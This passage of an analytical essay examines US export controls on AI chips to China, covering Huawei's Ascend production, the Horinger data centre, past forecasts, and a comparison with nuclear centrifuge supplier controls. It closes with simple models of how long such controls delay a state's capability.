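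SMIC makes do with DUV machines and repeated exposures. The extra exposures reduce the number of wafers a factory can process and raise the cost and the risk of errors. Huawei plans to get round the limit on density by stacking logic dies vertically, a technique it calls LogicFolding. The first Ascend chip to use it is due in 2030. Nvidia is expected to ship stacked logic two years earlier, using TSMC's much denser process.

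### Many weaker chips in one system

Huawei can also make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend chips, compared with 72 chips in Nvidia's standard rack. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* reports that CloudMatrix outperforms the Nvidia system but uses four times the power. The extra power use matters less in China than elsewhere, because electricity there is abundant and in some regions had fallen to $56 a megawatt-hour by 2025.

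Linking chips together gets harder as systems grow. All 384 chips in CloudMatrix can exchange data at full speed. Huawei's next system will connect 8,192 chips, but only neighbouring ones will have fast links, so programmers will have to keep most data traffic between neighbours. Huawei has not published measurements of how well this works.

Software has been another obstacle, particularly for training. When the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* calls the software for Chinese chips bug-prone and poorly documented.

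Running finished models on Chinese chips has proved easier than training new ones. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese chips as running popular models and starting to train some. The Chinese delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim examined in Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. By Epoch AI's figures, matching the computing power of one Nvidia Blackwell chip takes about 3.3 Ascend 910Cs or five Ascend 950s.

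Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimate that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Their range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s would put the share between 3 and 12 per cent. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images, estimated how much power the buildings could use, and used Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside.

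Horinger is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) dates the start of land clearing to October 2023 and the first working building to June 2025, and lists 170 megawatts of power for the site's computers. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists about 946 megawatts for Colossus 2, in Tennessee. Horinger has 18 per cent of Colossus 2's power but 7 per cent of its computing capacity, so Colossus 2 has about two and a half times as much computing capacity per megawatt.

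Nearly all the chips at Horinger are 910Cs, many of which contain TSMC logic and Korean memory. The site is therefore better evidence of what China could do with stockpiled foreign parts than of what it can make alone. A fourth AI building, expected to open in late December 2026, will probably hold 910Cs too. A fifth, due in early 2028, will use the Ascend 950.

### Earlier forecasts

Before the controls, the Chinese government aimed to meet 70 per cent of the country's demand for chips from domestic production by 2025. In January 2021 the market research firm IC Insights forecast that the share would be only about 19 per cent. Both figures cover all kinds of chips, so neither is specific to AI chips. Pessimism was justified for AI chips, since Huawei's best chip of 2025 still relied on foreign logic and memory.

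The American rules of October 2022 restricted tools for making logic chips at 14 to 16 nanometres and below, on the assumption that SMIC would struggle to get past that point without American equipment. SMIC had already done so, and Huawei's phone of August 2023 made this obvious. Three years later, SMIC still has not caught up with TSMC, and its best process is in the 5- to 7-nanometre class.

Peter Wennink, then the head of ASML, predicted in 2021 that export controls would lead China to make all of this technology itself within about fifteen years, or by about 2036. A prototype EUV machine in 2025 is consistent with that forecast. ASML stood to lose sales from the controls, so Wennink had a reason to emphasise how they might backfire.

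Later forecasts had more evidence but were not always more accurate. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made four times that many. Stockpiled foreign parts probably explain much of the difference, and a forecast based on Chinese factories alone would have missed them.

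The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* came closer, projecting that Huawei would produce 5 per cent of Nvidia's computing power in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Epoch AI now puts the 2026 share at just under 4 per cent. This supports the projection but does not fully confirm it, since the newer figure is also a model estimate, not taken from Huawei's accounts.

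### Are the controls futile?

Gupta and colleagues argued in 2024 that better software was eroding the advantage American chip controls were meant to protect. Their main example is Hunyuan-Large, a Tencent model that was among the best openly available when it came out that November. Tencent trained it on Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to stay within the American limits. Its engineers got more from the hardware through techniques such as activating only part of the model for each word and doing the arithmetic with less precise numbers.

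Tencent's example shows that the 2024 performance limits allowed useful chips through. It is weaker evidence against stricter limits, because Tencent was still using Nvidia hardware that the rules allowed it to buy. American laboratories can also use the same techniques on many more chips.

Better support for this view is that Chinese models have stayed close to American ones. Parekh reports estimates by DeepSeek researchers that the gap was about three to six months in October 2026, which is very small given that Nvidia produces 25 times as much computing power as Huawei. But Chinese laboratories were also renting Nvidia chips and training on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation. American companies began to police distillation much more aggressively in September. The DeepSeek researchers thought the gap could widen to nine months if distillation stopped completely,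 an estimate that predates the rule on renting. The small gap therefore does not establish that chips are unimportant, because it may reflect how many ways round the controls there were.

Somala and Bye (2026) take the opposing view on grounds of quantity, concluding in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that the controls limit Huawei's most important means of increasing computing power. Evidence from China supports this. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because it cannot make enough for customers at home. In January, eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) reported that Chinese executives had openly acknowledged the gap in computing power.

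If Huawei's Ascend 950DT costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, Nvidia's B300 provides about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. The two chips are about equal in memory bandwidth per dollar, which often matters more when a model is generating text. China's shortage is therefore likely to hurt the training of new models more than the running of existing ones.

The controls explain only part of the gap. Nvidia and TSMC were well ahead before 2022, and American companies spend more. A commenter on the forum post *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* gives a rough figure of four to five times as much investment as Chinese companies. Without the controls, Huawei could have kept using TSMC and Korean memory, but it would also have had to compete with Nvidia for Chinese customers. The controls probably reduced the total computing power available to China while increasing the share of it that Huawei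 supplies.

Beijing's import restrictions have made China's chip shortage harder to attribute to Washington. The Council on Foreign Relations warned that selling China 3 million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce domestically until at least 2028. Deliveries seem to have been far smaller, with several large internet companies receiving about 10,000 chips each. American licences were available for some of the rest, but the Chinese government chose to leave hundreds of thousands of chips in warehouses, accepting a larger shortage now to guarantee Huawei a market.

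## What the centrifuge record implies for the lifetime of AI chip controls

Supplier controls probably delayed Pakistan's first bomb's worth of uranium by a year or two, and Iran's first enrichment plant by zero to four years. If controls on AI chips worked the same way, those imposed in October 2022 would already be near the end of their useful life. The comparison is fairly good for a state that wants a particular AI capability, but poor for one that wants to match the leading country, because the leader's computing power keeps growing. The controls could therefore stop denying China any given capability within a few years but still keep it behind the leader for much longer.

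### Chips as centrifuges, chips as uranium

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) compares training an AI model with enriching uranium. A chip corresponds to a centrifuge, a data centre to an enrichment plant, and data to the material being enriched. The paper finds the comparison encouraging, because governments have more or less managed the risks of enrichment for decades and chips have fewer suppliers. Each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas some steps in chipmaking depend on a single company.

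The strength of a chokepoint depends on how many manufacturers there are and how long a newcomer would need to start production. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but Chinese firms were making useful quantities about a year and a half after the United States imposed controls on it. Extreme-ultraviolet lithography is a much better chokepoint because it has one supplier and China has only a prototype.

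Sastry and colleagues also point out that chips are harder to detect at a border than uranium because they are not radioactive. But centrifuge parts such as bellows and magnets are not radioactive either.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium", and they liken the computing power behind a model to the fissile material in a bomb. Chips are more like centrifuges, because a chip can train one model after another, whereas a bomb uses up its uranium. Hendrycks and colleagues would aim chip controls mainly at terrorists and small hostile states, and rely on the threat of sabotage to restrain superpowers. Terrorists and small states resemble Libya more than China, because they have no prospect of making advanced chips themselves. Controls would therefore work against them for as long as governments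 could prevent smuggling.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that borrows from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Exporting countries would sell large quantities of advanced chips only to states that met international safety standards, and an agency modelled on the IAEA would check compliance. The 1974 trigger list worked in a similar way. A buyer that can get the goods by accepting inspection has less reason to make them itself. But Belfield expects that China would probably stay outside the agency, so the proposal doesn't solve the hardest case.

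### Late controls, civilian uses and redesigns

Washington restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM) two years after it restricted chips, and it restricted rented computing power two years after that. Britain had been similarly slow to control inverters, and in both cases the buyer used the delay to stock up. Belfield argues that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because new generations quickly make them uncompetitive. Maraging steel, by contrast, would have been as useful to Iran in 2022 as in 2013. But the HBM that Chinese firms bought before December 2024 has kept some of Huawei's production going for more than a year, into 2026.

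So far, civilian uses have complicated chip controls less than they complicated controls on ring magnets. Sastry and colleagues estimate that AI chips for data centres made up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips produced in 2022, and fewer than 1 in 400,000 chips of any kind. Officials can therefore license them without searching the whole electronics trade. That may change if developers learn to train large models on many linked gaming processors. Gupta and colleagues cite reports that Chinese users already run AI work on gaming cards. A performance threshold low enough to cover those cards would also cover a huge consumer market. Controls on ring magnets faced the same difficulty because the IR-1 centrifuge could use undemanding ones.

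Buyers also redesign their products around the parts they cannot get. Iran replaced steel with carbon fibre, and Huawei gave half its 2026 chips slower memory. Huawei also plans a more ambitious redesign, stacking logic dies, which depends on bonding machines that American controls mostly do not cover. Epoch AI reports that China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of these machines, rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent by the fourth quarter. But the United States restricts some of the tools Huawei would need to raise yields or to stack three or more layers. Stacking may therefore only partly make up for the parts Huawei cannot buy, much as carbon fibre gave Iran a working IR-6 centrifuge with disappointing output.

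### Whether refusal speeds up home production

Refusing to sell something gives the buyer a reason to make it. Pakistan copied its British inverters, and Iran opened its own carbon fibre factories. Chip controls may also bring domestic suppliers more customers, because a Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia may buy from Huawei. Epoch AI describes how this could improve Huawei's software. Chinese laboratories would find faults in it while training demanding models, and Huawei would fix them and learn what its next chip needed. Nvidia's software improved in the same way. The process has barely begun at Huawei, because Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them.

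Ansari cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict controls can backfire by speeding up a rival's innovation, while lenient ones allow evasion to continue. But China would probably have built up its chip industry anyway. The government's target for domestic chip production and SMIC's first 7-nanometre chip both came before the October 2022 controls. Those efforts may partly have been a response to earlier American restrictions on particular firms. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes those restrictions as the start of the policy.

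That explanation fits China's later actions less well. In 2026 Beijing held back imports of Nvidia chips that Washington had licensed. In March 2026 the Chinese firm Naura unveiled its own bonding machine, although Chinese companies could still buy foreign ones. China was replacing goods it could still buy, so it did not need an embargo to motivate it, though fear of a future embargo may be one of its reasons.

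Refusing to sell to a country can also deprive it of the means to produce at home. Iran had a motive to make its own carbon fibre, but in 2025 it was still buying the fibre, and the equipment to make it, abroad. The effect therefore depends on what suppliers refuse to sell. Withholding finished chips gives Chinese chipmakers more customers without stopping them from manufacturing, while withholding lithography machines limits what they can make. A policy that blocked chips but allowed sales of tools would be the most likely to backfire.

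*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also favours stricter limits on chipmaking equipment than on chips, for a different reason. AI chips typically last only a few years, so selling them has a relatively short-lived effect.

The American controls have probably brought forward some of China's domestic production and lowered its quality. But producing something at home earlier does not mean gaining the capability sooner. Pakistan could have had more inverters sooner by buying them than by copying them, and its own workshop helped mainly when suppliers refused further orders.

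### Where the comparison breaks down

The amount of uranium needed for a simple bomb does not change, so a few thousand centrifuges of a 1960s design are still more than enough to produce it. This is why Kemp's finding that many countries could build such centrifuges matters so much. AI has no comparable fixed requirement. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, a site that matched the largest today would have less than a third of the largest site's capacity in a year.

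AI chips are also needed in much larger quantities than centrifuges. Huawei's data centre at Horinger contains about 113,000 AI chips, roughly five times the number of centrifuges Iran had installed in May 2025, and the world's largest data centre is far more powerful. One smuggled shipment of chips makes little difference to a country on China's scale, whereas a single purchase of carbon fibre could supply Iran's rotor workshops for years.

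Smuggling can still help a country that needs chips in large numbers. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, about a third of the country's total computing power. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

China also has far more industry to draw on than Pakistan or Iran. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China, compared with 56 in the United States. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Horinger alone at $6.4 billion, more than six times what Iraq spent on its nuclear weapons effort, before adjusting for inflation.

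China can fund much of its learning through sales to ordinary customers. Huawei plans to practise stacking logic on several generations of phone chips before trying it on AI chips. Phone chips are smaller and run cooler, and Huawei sells tens of millions of phones. Iran had no comparable civilian market that would let it practise making centrifuge bellows.

Trained AI models also spread more easily than enriched uranium, because anyone who obtains a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can copy them. Sastry and colleagues see no nuclear equivalent to releasing weights. Knowing how a bomb works has not been enough to build one, whereas someone with moderate skill who downloads a model's weights can skip the expensive training. Even if a chip control worked perfectly, the capability could spread on the day a developer published its model. The recipient would still need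 chips to run the model, but far fewer than it took to train it.

### Two lifetimes

How long a control lasts depends on whether we say it ends when the controlled state reaches a fixed capability, such as the leader's present level, or when it catches up with the leader. Only the fixed capability matters for a first nuclear weapon, but for chips the two dates can be many years apart.

Suppose a state has 7 per cent of the leader's computing capacity. This is the share that Cottier and Bye found for Horinger, and it compares two data centres, not two countries. Suppose too that the state triples its capacity every year, a growth rate invented for the example. If s is the state's share and g its yearly growth factor, then

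time to the leader's present level = ln(1/s) / ln(g) = ln(14.3) / ln(3) ≈ 2.4 years

The leader will not stand still in the meantime. If its capacity grows by a factor of L each year, then

time to parity = ln(1/s) / ln(g/L), or never if g is no larger than L

If the leader's computing power also triples every year, the state's stays at 7 per cent of it. After 2.4 years the state has as much as the leader had at the start, but by then the leader has 14 times that amount.

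| State's yearly growth (invented) | Time to the leader's present level | Time to parity if the leader triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 3.8 years | Never, and its share shrinks |
| Triples | 2.4 years | Never, and its share stays at 7% |
| Quadruples | 1.9 years | 9.2 years |

A control that slows the state from quadrupling to tripling therefore delays a fixed capability by only six months, but it delays parity indefinitely. Someone who measured only the first delay would conclude that the control had achieved very little.

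Tripling each year is a realistic rate for the leaders. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025 and that OpenAI's grew about fourfold a year. Tripling looks too fast for Horinger, which Epoch AI expects to grow from 81,000 H100-equivalents to 141,000 by early 2028, or about 45 per cent a year. At that rate, Horinger would take about seven years to reach the capacity of today's largest site. Huawei could build faster elsewhere, so Horinger's growth is weak evidence about China as a whole.

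Huawei's total output is a better guide. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, up from 880,000 in 2026. Output would roughly double each year and pass Nvidia's 2026 level of 23 million in about 2031, a lag of about five years. But Epoch AI expects Nvidia's output to roughly double each year as well, to nearly 100 million in 2028, so the gap would hardly narrow.

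These forecasts cover only what Huawei can make, and China can also get computing power from abroad. A single decision to sell China 3 million H200s could let it reach a given capability two or three years sooner, based on the Council on Foreign Relations' estimate of how long China would need to make that much computing power itself.

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) is more sceptical, arguing that controls have had limited long-run success in stopping technology from spreading and that there is little evidence that any resulting performance gap will last. The centrifuge record supports the first point, since Pakistan and Iran both built enrichment plants despite controls.

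The record does not support the point about performance. In 2022, thirty-five years after Iran received its first drawings, its IR-6 centrifuge produced less than a twentieth as much as Urenco's best machines had in 2004. The gap lasted for decades, though controls explain only part of it. It did little to reduce the danger Iran posed, because the IR-6 was good enough for a weapons programme.

### Cheaper training

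The computing power needed to train a model of a given standard keeps falling. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given level of performance, which shortens the time it takes to reach a fixed capability. The performance effect is that every developer, including the largest, gets better performance from the same budget, which helps to keep the leader ahead.

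Between 2012 and 2022, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a standard image-recognition task every nine months, which is a factor of about 2.5 a year. If the same rate applied to the model that the state in the example wanted, the calculation would become

ln(14.3) / [ln(3) + ln(2.5)] ≈ 1.3 years

Under these assumptions, a perfectly enforced chip control that stopped the state from adding any chips would keep it from reaching the leader's present capability for only about 2.9 years.

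The rate for image recognition may be wrong for language models, which had been studied less, according to Pilz and colleagues. In their example, training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to have matched its performance for a tenth of the price. Cheaper computing may account for part of that saving.

The calculation also assumes that better methods reach the controlled state. Leading companies can keep their discoveries secret, which would lengthen both lifetimes. So far secrecy does not seem to have slowed Chinese laboratories much, though renting Nvidia chips and training on the outputs of American models helped them stay close. The controls may also have pushed them to use computing power more efficiently, though Sastry and colleagues think developers everywhere already had very strong reasons to do so.

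Some capabilities take so little computing power that chip controls hardly affect them. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, needed about a hundredth of the computing power used to train GPT-4. If a specialised biological model trained with that little computing power proved dangerous, a control designed for the largest data centres would not stop a state from training it.

A state far short of parity in computing power may also be at little disadvantage in some uses of AI. Pilz and colleagues note that for some tasks, better performance has little value beyond a certain level. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a larger computer gives almost no advantage at that task. Where rivals compete directly, as in trading, even a small lead can be valuable. How much a permanent 7 per cent share would weaken a state therefore depends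 on what it wants AI for.

### Using the time gained

Sastry and colleagues suggest that controls on computing may affect when a capability spreads rather than whether it does. If so, the value of these controls depends on what governments do during the delay, as it did with centrifuges. The United States gave the Afghan war priority over stopping Pakistan's enrichment programme. With Iran, governments negotiated limits that held back its advanced centrifuges for years.

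Defenders can use the time to prepare. Pilz and colleagues expect the developers with the most computing power to encounter dangerous capabilities first. They want governments to require those developers to test for these capabilities and share what they find, so that others can prepare before weaker developers catch up. In computer security, defenders could use the strongest models to find software flaws before attackers with weaker models exploit them. A year's warning helps less in biology, where Pilz and colleagues think the attacker may have a large advantage that better models cannot overcome.

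The estimates above suggest that chip controls delay a state from reaching a fixed level of capability by about one to seven years, and negotiation takes longer than that. Belfield notes that governments agreed on the IAEA's standard inspection terms only in the early 1970s, thirteen years after founding the agency. Governments that wait for a control to take effect before they start negotiating will probably not reach agreement in time, unless they can adapt existing institutions. Chinese parity with the newest chips is much further off, so access to those chips could remain a useful bargaining tool for longer. It becomes less useful as Chinese chips improve, and Beijing's willingness to leave licensed Nvidia chips in warehouses suggests that it is already less useful than American officials might hope.

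Governments can also prolong a control by updating it. Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing the thresholds at least once a year, because a limit that is sensible today may soon cover ordinary products or miss dangerous ones. The Nuclear Suppliers Group left its list unchanged for more than a decade. At the nine-month halving rate, the computing needed for a given model would fall by a factor of about 10,000 in ten years.

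Suppliers could control AI chips after selling them, which was never possible with centrifuge parts such as bellows, which work for whoever has them. Hendrycks and colleagues propose using firmware, the software built into a device, to make a chip check its location and stop working if someone moves it to a forbidden country. This would help against smuggling but would not affect chips that China makes for itself.
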